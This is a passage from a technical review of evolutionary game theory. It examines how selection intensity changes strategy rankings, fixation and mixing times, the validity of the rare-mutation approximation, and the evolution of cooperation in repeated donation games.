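As β increases, defectors rise from last place, passing cooperators near β = 0.014 and punishers near β = 0.05. The punishers' share grows at first, so anyone who looked only at β up to 0.02 would expect stronger selection to increase it further.

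In a population with only punishers and defectors, punishers would rank above defectors at every β. Their margin is 98, because fines greatly reduce defectors' payoffs once punishers are common. But a lone punisher has to fine everyone else in its group, so it earns 1.58 less than the defectors, whereas a lone cooperator earns only 0.42 less. Punishers earn less than defectors until there are 32 of them. Their chance of taking over from defectors falls from 1% at β = 0.01 to 0.25% at β = 0.1 and 0.03% at β = 0.2.

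A population of punishers can return to defection through cooperation. Without defectors there is nobody to punish, so cooperators and punishers earn the same, and a lone cooperator takes over from punishers with probability 1/N, or 1%, at every β. Defectors then take over from cooperators with a probability that rises from 1.2% to 8% over the range in the table. Stronger selection therefore blocks the move from defection to punishment but not the return. Defectors come to dominate even though punishers beat them in a pairwise comparison of summed payoffs and no strategy beats punishers outright.

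The game comes from a model that Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) analysed in *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* for a range of selection intensities, with a fine of 2 and a punishment cost of 1. They used linear fitness, and their highest intensity corresponds to β = 0.18. At slightly higher intensities, a defector fined by four punishers would have negative fitness. In the compulsory game, punishers were the most common strategy only under weak selection, and at the highest intensity defectors prevailed 99.6% of the time.

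For weak selection, they derived the condition under which punishers dominate:

3(G − r) < G(G − 1)(fine − cost of punishing)

where G is the group size and r the factor that multiplies the pot, and a contribution costs 1. The margins explain it. Punishers tie with cooperators, so their total is their margin over defectors. Defectors have the same margin with the opposite sign, plus their margin over cooperators. Punishers are therefore ahead of defectors if twice their margin over defectors exceeds the defectors' margin over cooperators, which for large populations gives the inequality above. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3, it reads 6 < 14. If defectors retaliate until fining costs as much as being fined, the right-hand side is zero and punishers lose their lead even at weak selection.

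### The option to stay out

The main result of *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) concerns a fourth strategy, non-participation. Non-participants stay out of the common project and receive a small fixed income of 1. Participants earn more than this if everybody contributes and less if everybody defects. Hauert and colleagues compare the versions of the game at a single selection intensity, equivalent to β = 0.33, with a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.3.

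| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Voluntary, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Voluntary, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Voluntary, with non-participants punished too | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

When participation is voluntary, a single non-participant takes over a population of defectors with probability 25%, because defectors have nobody to exploit. Punishers therefore no longer need to invade defectors themselves. In a population of non-participants, a lone punisher or cooperator finds no partners and gets the same fixed income as everyone else, so it has no initial disadvantage. A second one makes the project worthwhile. Each of the two strategies takes over from non-participants with probability 7%. If cooperators take over, defectors soon replace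 them and the cycle starts again. If punishers take over, they remain for a long time, because the population can leave that state only by drifting to cooperation, which has probability 1%.

This route remains available as β rises, which is why the voluntary result is more robust than the compulsory one. When Hauert and colleagues varied the intensity of selection, punishers' dominance weakened only at very small intensities. At the top of the range, punishers dominated 67% of the time in a population of 100 and more than 80% of the time in a population of 1,000. In the voluntary game without punishment, cooperators were the most common under weak selection, but non-participants led by 44% to 41% at the highest intensity shown in the paper's diagram of the cycle. The evidence covers only moderate intensities because linear fitness limits how high β can go.

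Later models add other ways to punish. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compare fines imposed by individual players with a system in which players pay into a punishment fund before the joint project begins. García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, consider antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators. Selection can still favour cooperation in a voluntary game if defectors can punish cooperators but loners cannot. According to *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, the ranking of strategies also changes with β in both of these models, and both studies used the limit of strong selection to simplify their results. Their conclusions about which kind of punishment succeeds therefore need to be checked separately for weak selection.

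### Opting out of a game between two players

Jeong and colleagues studied a simpler case where the crossings can be predicted. Players either take part in a donation game with benefit 1 and cost c, or opt out as loners. Both players get a payoff of g if either is a loner. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators rank above defectors under weak selection if c is below 1/5, whatever the value of g. Under strong selection, they do so if c is below g.

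The strong-selection condition follows from the cycle in which defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners. A single defector among cooperators has an advantage of about c, and a single loner among defectors has one of about g. If g is larger than c, the population leaves defection more readily than it leaves cooperation, so it spends more time cooperating.

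The two conditions can disagree in either direction. With 100 individuals and exponential fitness, Jeong and colleagues found these crossings:

| Cost c | Loner's payoff g | Ahead at low β | Crossing | Ahead at high β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Cooperators | β ≈ 0.08 | Defectors |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Defectors | β ≈ 0.1 | Cooperators |

In the first row c equals g, so the large-population condition gives a tie. With 100 individuals, defectors have a slight advantage because a cooperator can't receive its own gift.

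They also found a case with two crossings, on a ring of 10,000 individuals who each play with two neighbours and whose offspring replace a neighbour of the parent. With c = 0.25 and g = 0.6, cooperators were ahead of defectors only for β between about 0.0003 and 0.25. Defectors were ahead at both extremes, so checking only the two limits would miss the reversal, which spans nearly three orders of magnitude of β.

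The number of loner strategies also affects the ranking. If the model has two that behave identically, the weak-selection threshold for c rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and in the limit of strong selection, cooperators lead whenever loners earn more than defectors earn from each other. This happens because mutants now opt out twice as often, even though the possible behaviours are the same. A ranking therefore depends partly on how the modeller divides behaviour into strategies, and that division can determine whether β changes the ranking.

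### How often rankings change in random games

*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* tests whether rank changes are unusual by drawing every payoff independently at random, from either a uniform or a normal distribution. For 2 million games per case, it computes abundances across a range of β, using the rare-mutation chain and the Fermi rule. It uses a population of 30 to calculate how often rank changes occur with different numbers of strategies.

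| Strategies | Pairs of strategies | Games with at least one rank change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | About a quarter |
| 4 | 6 | More than half |
| 8 | 28 | Nearly all |

The choice of distribution made little difference. One game with three strategies had four swaps, and so five different rankings. The swaps moved to lower β as the population grew from 30 to 60.

These results show that rank changes don't require a specially constructed game. But much of the increase down the table comes from having more pairs of strategies that could swap. Suppose each pair independently had about a 9% chance of swapping, which would change the ranking in a quarter of games with three strategies. The same chance would change it in 44% of games with four strategies and 93% of games with eight. Real pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that a ranking of eight strategies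 is almost certain to change somewhere, while the order of any two particular strategies may well stay the same.

The count also gives every swap equal weight, so a swap between strategies with abundances of 2% and 1.9% counts as much as a change in the leader. The search extends to the largest β that doesn't cause numerical overflow. At such intensities some strategies practically never occur, yet a swap between two of them still counts. The paper separately counts changes in the most abundant strategy, which is a more useful measure for finding out which behaviour will prevail. Even a new leader may be only slightly ahead, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with loners.

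Another limitation is that independent payoffs exclude games with a fixed ranking, because they make it practically impossible for the margins around a loop to add up to exactly zero. The games researchers study usually have more structure. Several strategies may share the same cost and benefit, or behave identically towards some opponents. This structure can prevent rank changes, as with levels of generosity, or help produce them, as when cooperators and punishers earn the same in the absence of defectors. The frequency of rank changes in random games is therefore not an estimate of how many published rankings would change.

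The rare-mutation chain is also unsuitable for some random games at high β. Two strategies coexist if each does better than the other while rare, which happens with probability one quarter for a random pair. At least one such pair occurs in 54% of random games with three strategies. Antal and colleagues point out that coexistence can last for a time that grows exponentially with population size, so the chain is valid only if mutations are extraordinarily rare. In many of the random games, some of the swaps at high β may therefore occur only in the simplified chain and not in a population with a realistic mutation rate.

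## Waiting times and mutation rates

The rare-mutation chain gives the share of time a population spends with each strategy in the very long run. At high β, this average can be misleading for two reasons. In a coordination game, a population may stay at its starting outcome for an impractically long time. In a game like the Snowdrift game, selection maintains a mixture of strategies, so the population may almost never reach the single-strategy states that the chain tracks.

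### Leaving a coordinated outcome

In the earlier coordination game with a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2, a population at high β spends nearly all of its time in the long run at all-B, the risk-dominant outcome. But if it starts at all-A, where everyone earns most, the first B mutant earns about 1 less (a − c) than the A players around it. This disadvantage shrinks as B spreads and disappears when a third of the population uses B.

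B can take over only by passing through all these states against the direction of selection. Under the Fermi rule, its chance of doing so falls roughly as exp(−β × the sum of the disadvantages). A larger population has more such states, so the sum is proportional to N. The disadvantages form a triangle of height a − c and base N(a − c)/(a − b − c + d), which gives a sum of about

N(a − c)² / [2(a − b − c + d)] = N/6

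The number of B mutants that must appear before one takes over therefore grows roughly as exp(βN/6). The fixation formula gives these averages:

| β | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 190 | 7,400 |
| 1 | 51 | 2,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 300 | 300,000 | 250 billion |

A generation is N steps, so each individual has on average one chance to revise its strategy. If a mutant appears once every 100 generations, a population of 80 at β = 1 stays at all-A for more than 200 million generations. The return from all-B takes far longer, with a waiting time that grows roughly as exp(2βN/3), which is why the long-run average favours B so heavily.

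A successful mutant can take a long time to appear, but it then takes over quickly. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* shows that for small β, the conditional fixation time changes in proportion to −β(a − b − c + d), so in coordination games it gets shorter as selection gets stronger.

### Leaving a stable mixture

In the Snowdrift game with a = 3, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 1, the two strategies earn the same when about half the population cooperates. As cooperators become rarer, their advantage grows from 0 to b − d = 1, so chance has to work against ever stronger selection to eliminate them. The payoff differences again form a triangle, now with an area of about N/4. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, derived the average time, in steps, until cooperators disappear from such a mixture. For the Fermi rule in large populations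 it grows as

√N × exp(βN(b − d)² / [2(c − a + b − d)])

The formula for the time until defectors disappear has (c − a)² in place of (b − d)². Both exponents are βN/4 in this game. The next table gives the exact average number of generations until either strategy disappears from a population that starts half cooperative and has no mutation.

| β | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 54 | 110 |
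| 0.5 | 71 | 600 | 55,000 |
| 1 | 260 | 23,000 | 330 million |
| 2 | 5,800 | 79 million | 26 quadrillion |

The long stay in the mixture also explains why Traulsen and colleagues found that the starting number of cooperators hardly affects who wins. With N = 20 and β = 1.9 (equivalent to β = 0.1 with their summed payoffs), the fixation formula gives cooperators a 2.4% chance of taking over from any starting number between 5 and 15. Even 19 cooperators facing a single defector win only 16% of the time. The defector usually spreads until the population reaches the mixture, and from there the outcome no longer depends on the starting number.

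With mutation, neither strategy disappears for good, so a more useful measure than fixation time is the mixing time, which is how long the probabilities of the population's possible states take to come within a chosen distance of their long-run values. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated it for populations of 100 with a mutation rate of about 1%. In a coordination game, stronger selection lengthened the mixing time because the population became stuck near whichever outcome it reached first. In a coexistence game, stronger selection shortened it because selection drives the population into the mixture where it spends most of its time. Both trends are the opposite of those for fixation times without mutation.

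At high β, a long-run average can describe a Snowdrift population well after only a short time, provided the calculation includes the mixed states. In a coordination game, the average may be correct but match no state that anyone would observe. Black and colleagues used a symmetric game, so each strategy's average abundance was one half, but under strong selection the population was nearly always close to all-A or all-B.

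### The theorem behind the rare-mutation chain

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) formally justifies ignoring mixed states. It shows that as the mutation rate approaches zero, the share of time the full process spends in each state approaches the share in the chain on the uniform states. The result assumes that an unused strategy can return only by mutation, and that without mutation every mixed population eventually becomes uniform. When mutation is rare, the chance that one mutant appears in a uniform population must be proportional to the mutation rate, and two simultaneous mutants must be much less likely than one. The chain on the uniform states must also have a single long-run distribution.

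Their proof considers the process only at the moments when the population is uniform. As the mutation rate μ approaches zero, the probability of moving from all-i to all-j between two such moments, divided by μ, approaches the relative frequency of mutations to j times the fixation probability of a j mutant, as assumed in the chain. When μ is small, the population spends a share of time proportional to μ with two strategies present, and an even smaller share with three or more.

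The relative frequencies of different mutations still matter in this limit. In an example with three strategies and ten individuals, the population spends 72%, 6% and 22% of its time at the three uniform states when all mutations are equally likely. If players of the second strategy mutate 100 times less often than the others, the shares become 10%, 87% and 3%. In the model of Kandori and colleagues, by contrast, such a change would not affect the limit as long as the ratio of the mutation rates stayed fixed, because leaving a coordinated outcome takes several simultaneous mutations.

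The theorem keeps β and N fixed while μ approaches zero. It guarantees that a small enough mutation rate exists for each β, but the same rate may not be small enough for every β.

### How rare mutations must be

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, calculated how fast the permitted mutation rate shrinks as the population grows. They let μ be the probability that the focal individual switches to the other strategy by mutation instead of comparing payoffs. They measured the chain's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate shares of time spent in each state.

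If two strategies do not coexist, a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) is low enough to keep the error small. The order of magnitude is the same for neutral drift, where a single mutant's strategy takes over or disappears after about 2N ln N steps on average in a large population, so mutants have to arrive less often than that. If the strategies coexist, the permitted rate shrinks at least as fast as exp(−N)/√N.

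Wu and colleagues absorb β into the payoffs, so their formula exp(−N)/√N does not show its effect. When β is written explicitly, the exponential factor for the Snowdrift game above is about exp(−βN/4), so stronger selection reduces the permitted mutation rate exponentially. If β falls as N grows so that Nβ stays constant, the 1/(N ln N) rule applies to every game, including those with coexistence. The results hold for any increasing copying rule whose slope varies continuously.

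A sweep over β can easily cross this boundary, because the mutation rate does not appear in the chain when mutants of every kind are equally likely. The next table compares the abundance of cooperators in the full process with the chain's prediction. It uses the same Snowdrift game with N = 20 and μ = 0.0001, which is more than 160 times lower than 1/(N ln N).

| β | Time with both strategies present | Cooperators, full process | Cooperators, rare-mutation chain |
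|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 28% | 27% |
| 1 | 22% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 45% | 0.03% |

The chain predicts that stronger selection steadily eliminates cooperation. In the full process, cooperation declines at first but recovers as the mixture becomes long-lived. The population would be uniform 95% of the time only if μ were below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 1 and below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at β = 4.

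With two strategies, the error affects only the level of cooperation. Defectors are ahead in both columns at every positive β, as the two-strategy theorem of Antal and colleagues implies. With three or more strategies, the error may also affect the ranking, because the chain may rank a strategy by how easily it replaces another when the two would actually coexist most of the time. Wu and colleagues speculate that their milder bound carries over to larger games that have no stable mixture of any of the strategies.

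### Working without the rare-mutation assumption

The full process is easy to solve for two strategies because it has only N + 1 states and the number of A players changes by at most one per step. The balance equations from the symmetry proof therefore give the exact share of time spent in each state. The figures for the full process in the last table come from this calculation.

With n strategies, the number of ways to divide N individuals among them is

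(N + n − 1)! / [N! (n − 1)!]

A population of 100 has 5,151 possible states with three strategies and about 177,000 with four, which a computer can handle. With eight strategies it has 26 billion. When several populations interact, their numbers of states multiply. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) gives the example of two populations of 20, with four strategies each, which have about 3 million joint states. For models of this size or larger, the rare-mutation chain is attractive mainly because solving the full process takes so much computation. A modeller can at least check each pair of strategies for coexistence and solve the two-strategy process exactly for the pairs that coexist.

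Direct simulation works with any number of strategies and any mutation rate, but a run measures the long-run average only if it covers many switches between outcomes. In the coordination game with N = 80 and β = 1, again with one mutant every 100 generations, a million-generation simulation that starts at all-A has a 99.5% chance of never leaving. One that starts at all-B would also stay there. Each result would look stable, and only comparing runs from different starting points would reveal the problem.

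When waits are this long, it makes more sense to ask where a population will be after a given time from a given start. The next table shows this for the coordination game with N = 20, starting at all-A, after enough time for an average of 100 mutants to appear. Mutation is rare enough for the chain to be accurate.

| β | At all-A in the long run | At all-A after 100 mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 21% |
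| 0.5 | 0.15% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.0002% | 14% |
| 2 | 5 in a trillion | 72% |

At β = 0.1 the population's state no longer depends on where it started. At higher intensities the two columns diverge, and above β = 0.5 they move in opposite directions. The long-run average would therefore give the wrong answer about whether stronger selection helps to preserve the payoff-dominant outcome. The answer also depends on the time horizon, since after 10,000 mutants the population would almost certainly have left all-A at β = 2 as well.

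### Small noise or a large population first

Economists often study the limits of very rare mutations and very large populations together, as theorists of weak selection do with small β and large N. In both cases, the order of the limits can change the prediction. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson treat mistakes in learning, rather than extremely improbable mutations, as the main source of noise. Waiting times can then be shorter than in models driven by mutation.

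In Hawk-Dove games, which have the same structure as the Snowdrift game, the result depends on whether the mutation rate goes to zero before or after the population becomes large. Sandholm (2010) explains why in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, with the population size fixed, a uniform population waits ever longer for a mutant, while the time a mix of Hawks and Doves takes to become uniform by chance stays finite, so the population is uniform nearly all the time. If the population becomes large first, with the mutation rate fixed, the mix lasts exponentially longer while mutants keep arriving, so the population is nearly always mixed.

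For a real population, both numbers are finite, and one can calculate which case applies. In the Snowdrift game at β = 1, the population is mixed half the time when μ is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ with 20 individuals, 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 40 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ with 80. Binmore and Samuelson argue that people experiment and make mistakes too often for the small-mutation limit to suit most economic settings, though it may suit genetic evolution. These figures support their argument for any sizeable group in which strategies coexist and selection is not weak.

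In coordination games with additive payoffs, both orders of limits select the risk-dominant strategy. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, proves a general result for two strategies that explains this. Under the Fermi rule, the outcome depends on the running total of the payoff differences π_A − π_B from all-B to each possible share of A. If the population becomes large first, it spends its time near the share where this total is highest. If mutation becomes rare first, only the totals at the two ends matter. In a coordination game the total is highest at one of the ends, so both orders give the same result. In the Snowdrift it is highest between the ends, and this peak has no effect if mutation becomes rare first.

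Sandholm also shows that a small change to the model removes the conflict. Suppose that each strategy has at least one person who never switches from it, perhaps because the decision is too unimportant to reconsider. Every strategy is then always available to copy, so the population no longer has to wait for a mutation to leave a nearly uniform state. With a fixed number of such people, both orders give the large-population prediction, and so does a model with no mutation at all. The rare-mutation chain for a Snowdrift game would therefore fail in a large population with just one committed cooperator and one committed defector.

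The order of limits also makes no difference in models like Blume's, where players can take up an unused strategy without waiting for a mutation. In these models, economists use "small noise" to mean large β, not rare mutation. Sandholm's 2010 paper covers a broad class of such models with two strategies and finds the same long-run outcome whether β or the population becomes large first.

These limit results all concern an infinite horizon. Over any fixed period, a large enough population closely follows the deterministic equation for its expected change, so the outcome of a coordination game depends more on the population's starting point than on risk dominance.

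## Repeated games: cooperation at intermediate intensity

In a one-shot donation game in a well-mixed population, cooperators do worse than defectors at every positive β. When the same two players meet many times, they can respond to each other's earlier moves, so cooperation can evolve. The level of cooperation is low when selection is weak, high over a wide middle range of β, and low again when selection is very strong. The rare-mutation chain reproduces little of this pattern because the highest levels of cooperation appear only if mutants keep arriving.

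A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the other player defected, only the player itself defected, or both defected. Always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0) and always-cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1). Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it cooperates with some probability q after the other player defects. These four strategies are reactive, meaning that they ignore the player's own last move. Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), is not reactive, because it repeats the player's own last move if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. Memory-two strategies depend on the previous two rounds and need 16 probabilities.

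The games below are donation games with a benefit of 1, and payoffs are averages per round unless stated otherwise. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player 1 − cost, and mutual defection gives each player 0.

### The cycle of cooperation and defection

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied finite populations of always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate players. The population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. It may spend nearly all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though always-defect is the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than any other strategy does against it.

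A population needs chance to move out of defection, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has nobody to cooperate with and at best earns what they earn. It gains an advantage only when a second tit-for-tat player appears. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a population of 100, tit-for-tat has a 1.3% chance of taking over from always-defect, slightly above the 1% expected under neutral drift. A generous player starts out worse off because it keeps forgiving defectors.

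Unconditional cooperators then replace reciprocators by drift in some models and with the help of selection in others. Without defectors or mistakes, the two behave identically, so one replaces the other by drift alone, at the neutral rate of 1/N whatever the value of β. If players make mistakes, one accidental defection sets off a round of retaliation between strict tit-for-tat players, so always-cooperate earns more and selection favours it. Selection also favours always-cooperate in the 2005 model, because a small amount is deducted from tit-for-tat's payoff for remembering the last move, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) explains. In both cases a higher β speeds up the loss of reciprocity.

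Selection then returns the population to defection, because defectors exploit unconditional cooperators from the start. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) report that such indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant allows another strategy to invade, make up more than 80% of transitions in populations above 500.

### What β does when mutation is rare

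*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) analysed a cycle of always-defect, generous tit-for-tat and always-cooperate under the Fermi rule. The simulations used only β = 10, but the rare-mutation chain can be calculated from the same payoffs at any β. The table gives the results for a cost of 0.7, a forgiveness probability of 0.1 and 100 players.

| β | Generous tit-for-tat takes over from always-defect | Always-defect takes over from always-cooperate | Time in full cooperation |
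|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% | 7% | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.09% | 30% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.87% | 51% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 76% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 99.9% | 0.05% |

The first row simply reflects that two of the three strategies cooperate. Cooperation then falls, recovers a little and collapses. It recovers because stronger selection protects generous tit-for-tat from direct invasion by a defector, whose chance of taking over drops from 0.58% at β = 0.1 to 0.05% at β = 0.5. It collapses because generous tit-for-tat earns less than always-defect until 28 players use it, and at high β it almost never reaches that number, while the neutral step from generous tit-for-tat to always-cooperate keeps its 1% chance at every β. Punishers lost their lead in the compulsory public goods game for the same reason.

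Larger populations make this worse. The chance of escaping from defection falls roughly as exp(−0.009βN) in this example, and Tkadlec and colleagues prove that, at any positive β, the share of time spent cooperating goes to zero as N grows. The presence of always-cooperate causes this decline. With only always-defect and generous tit-for-tat available, a large population ends up cooperating nearly all the time if q is below (1 − cost)/(1 + cost), which is 0.18 here.

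### How frequent mutation protects reciprocity

With the same three strategies, the same cost and β still at 10, Tkadlec and colleagues found about 90% cooperation at mutation rates between 2.5% and 6%. At rates below 0.4%, almost everyone defected.

Mutation helps cooperation at both weak points of the cycle. New reciprocators keep appearing among defectors, so they are more likely to reach the number at which they start to do better than defectors. New defectors also keep appearing among cooperators, which gives generous tit-for-tat players an advantage over unconditional cooperators. If 1% of the population defects, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 in every round with a defector, while a generous tit-for-tat player loses only 0.07, so their average payoffs differ by 0.0063. At β = 10, an unconditional cooperator then copies a generous tit-for-tat player 51.6% of the time, compared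 with 50% if their payoffs were equal.

As with weak selection, whether this small bias can stop the drift depends on the bias multiplied by Nβ. That product is 6.3 with 100 players and 63 with 1,000. Reciprocity should therefore persist better in a larger population when mutants are common, which is the opposite of what happens when they are rare.

Mutation helps cooperation only up to a point. If players always pick strategies at random, no strategy can become common, and cooperation among reactive strategies settles at 50%. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because defectors do best in a random mixture. It then jumps to a high level, and declines when mutants become rare. The best mutation rates for cooperation were between 1% and 3% in the full space of reactive strategies with 100 players, and between 3% and 5% for memory-one strategies.

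### Large populations and a wide range of β

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. In each generation, every individual plays one randomly chosen partner and any individuals that choose it, for an average of two games. All individuals then update at once. With probability μ, an individual adopts a random new strategy; otherwise, it compares payoffs with a random role model using the Fermi rule. Because individuals don't have to play everyone else, computing time grows only in proportion to the population size N.

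Mutants can have any strategy in the strategy space, but extreme cooperation probabilities are favored. Each of a mutant's cooperation probabilities is 0.0001 (the minimum) with probability 1/3, 0.9999 (the maximum) with probability 1/3, and otherwise somewhere in between. Because no cooperation probability can be exactly 0 or 1, every player occasionally makes a mistake.

The most detailed tests of selection intensity, β, use donation games in which the cost is 95% or 99% of the benefit. Nowak measured efficiency, the average payoff as a share of the possible range, which equals the cooperation rate in a donation game. For memory-one strategies and a cost of 95% of the benefit, he varied β from 0.1 to 10,000 and the mutation rate, μ, from 0.00001 to 0.1 in populations of 100, 500 and 1,000.

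At β = 0.1, cooperation was practically absent at every population size. At β = 100, a population of 1,000 spent more than 90% of its time in a cooperative state for any μ between about 0.0003 and 0.04. Stronger selection narrowed this window from below, raising the lowest μ at which cooperation prevailed from about 0.0001 at β = 100 to 0.0008 at β = 1,000 and 0.006 at β = 10,000. Cooperation declined most in the smallest population, which had 100 players and at β = 10,000 was cooperative no more than about 15% of the time, even at the best μ.

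With 1,000 players and μ fixed at 0.01, efficiency was low up to β = 1 and then rose steeply. Nowak's main text gives the best values of β as roughly 10 to 5,000, while the supplement describes a plateau from about 100 to 1,000. On that plateau, players cooperated about 97% of the time at a cost of 0.95 and 93% at a cost of 0.99, but cooperation collapsed at higher β.

### Why these values of β are so large

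In most of the earlier examples, payoffs differed by 1 or more, so a β of 100 would make copying nearly certain. Here mutual cooperation yields only 0.05 or 0.01 more than mutual defection, but when a defector meets an unconditional cooperator, the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 0.95 or 0.99. The same β therefore produces weak selection between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but strong selection between a defector and the cooperator it exploits.

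| β | Copying a player from a cooperating pair instead of staying a defector (cost 0.95) | The same (cost 0.99) | Exploited cooperator copies the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 50.02% | 55% |
| 1 | 51% | 50.2% | 88% |
| 10 | 62% | 52.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

At β = 1, losses from being exploited affect which strategies spread, but the gain from mutual cooperation has little effect. This is consistent with the slight dip in efficiency that Nowak found at that intensity. The gain starts to matter at about β = 10 when the cost of cooperation is 0.95 and at about β = 100 when it is 0.99, and the range that supports cooperation begins at a higher β in the second game.

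Raising β can help cooperation evolve even when its cost is close to the benefit. In Nowak's simulations with 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, cooperation at a cost of 0.99 failed at β = 10 but was nearly complete at β = 100. Nowak argues that only population size and mutation can help in such cases, because β multiplies the gain from cooperation and the temptation to exploit alike and so can't change their ratio. He is right about the ratio, but chance also affects the outcome, and a higher β makes the small gain larger relative to the effects of chance. A larger population can do the same. At β = 10, with ten mutants per generation, cooperation at this cost appeared above about 2,500 players and reached 91% with 100,000.

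Comparisons with other studies need the same conversion. In the 2005 model, players add up their payoffs over ten rounds, so mutual cooperation earns 30 and mutual defection 10. Under the Fermi rule, a β of 0.025 would have the same effect on this difference of 20 as a β of 10 has on a difference of 0.05.

### Why very strong selection brings defection back

Nowak explains the decline at high β by two opposing effects. Stronger selection makes the cooperative state more stable because players who deviate from it are less likely to be imitated. But it also makes the population less likely to leave the state of defection by chance, so escaping requires more mutants.

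The second effect depends on how much a lone reciprocator loses among defectors. If it forgives with probability q, it loses about q × cost per round. For a cost of 0.95, that is 0.095 at 10% forgiveness and 0.0095 at 1%. The strictest tit-for-tat player that Nowak's limits allow still responds to the defectors' rare mistakes and loses about 0.0001. A loss starts to affect copying noticeably when β times the loss approaches 1, which happens near β = 10 at 10% forgiveness, near 100 at 1%, and near 10,000 for strict tit-for-tat.

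As β rises, fewer kinds of reciprocator can spread by chance among defectors. At β = 100, a defector copies a lone strict tit-for-tat player almost half the time, about as often as if their payoffs were equal, but at β = 10,000 it does so only about 28% of the time. In a population of 1,000, five strict tit-for-tat players are enough for them to earn more than the defectors, but getting from one to five by chance becomes harder as β rises. More frequent mutation can compensate by supplying the missing players directly.

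This calculation covers only reactive strategies facing pure defectors, and memory-one populations are more varied. Nowak's evidence for the two effects is also indirect at high β. He reports how the population divides its time between states at each β, but gives the average length of cooperative and defective spells only for β = 10. A low share of cooperation at β = 10,000 could in principle come from short cooperative spells or from long defective ones. The need for more mutants at higher β favours his explanation, since mutants shorten the defective spells.

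The spell lengths at β = 10 show why population size matters. When mutation is rare, a defective spell lasts about 80,000 generations with 1,000 players and 270,000 with 100. At a μ of about 0.005, defective spells last only a few hundred generations. Mutation also shortens cooperative spells in the population of 100. But with 1,000 players, a μ of about 0.0003 lengthens them to around 50,000 generations, 2.5 times their length when mutation is rare. Here mutation protects against drift towards always-cooperate, as the product with Nβ predicts.

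Nowak also ran the process on other repeated games, including the Snowdrift game and Stag Hunt. At β = 10, with 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, memory-two strategies reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games on his grid. Memory-one strategies did not reach it in many Snowdrift games where players earn most by taking turns. This failure was due to the starting strategies, since populations that started with turn-taking strategies kept them. When he varied β for memory-one strategies, some games already lost efficiency at β = 1,000, where the 0.95 donation game remained efficient. Payoffs on the grid differ by much more than in the donation game, so the same β means stronger selection in the grid games.

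### Why earlier studies found less cooperation

Most earlier work found high levels of cooperation only when its benefit was well above its cost. In 2010 Imhof and Nowak introduced a process that became a standard tool for studying this question. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* explains that, in this process, a mutant drawn from the whole strategy space challenges a uniform population and takes over with the fixation probability from the Moran process. Mutation is therefore rare by construction.

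Baek and colleagues used this process and the rare-mutation chain with 100 players and linear fitness. Among the four deterministic reactive strategies, always-defect was the most common at both low and high selection strength, with a share of 62% in one example. It was also the most common in the weak-selection limit at every cost. Letting players remember their own move as well helped cooperation only when its cost was low. With 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and β of about 0.1, win-stay lose-shift was more common than always-defect at a low cost (26% to 11%), but less common when the cost exceeded half the benefit (8% to 27%).

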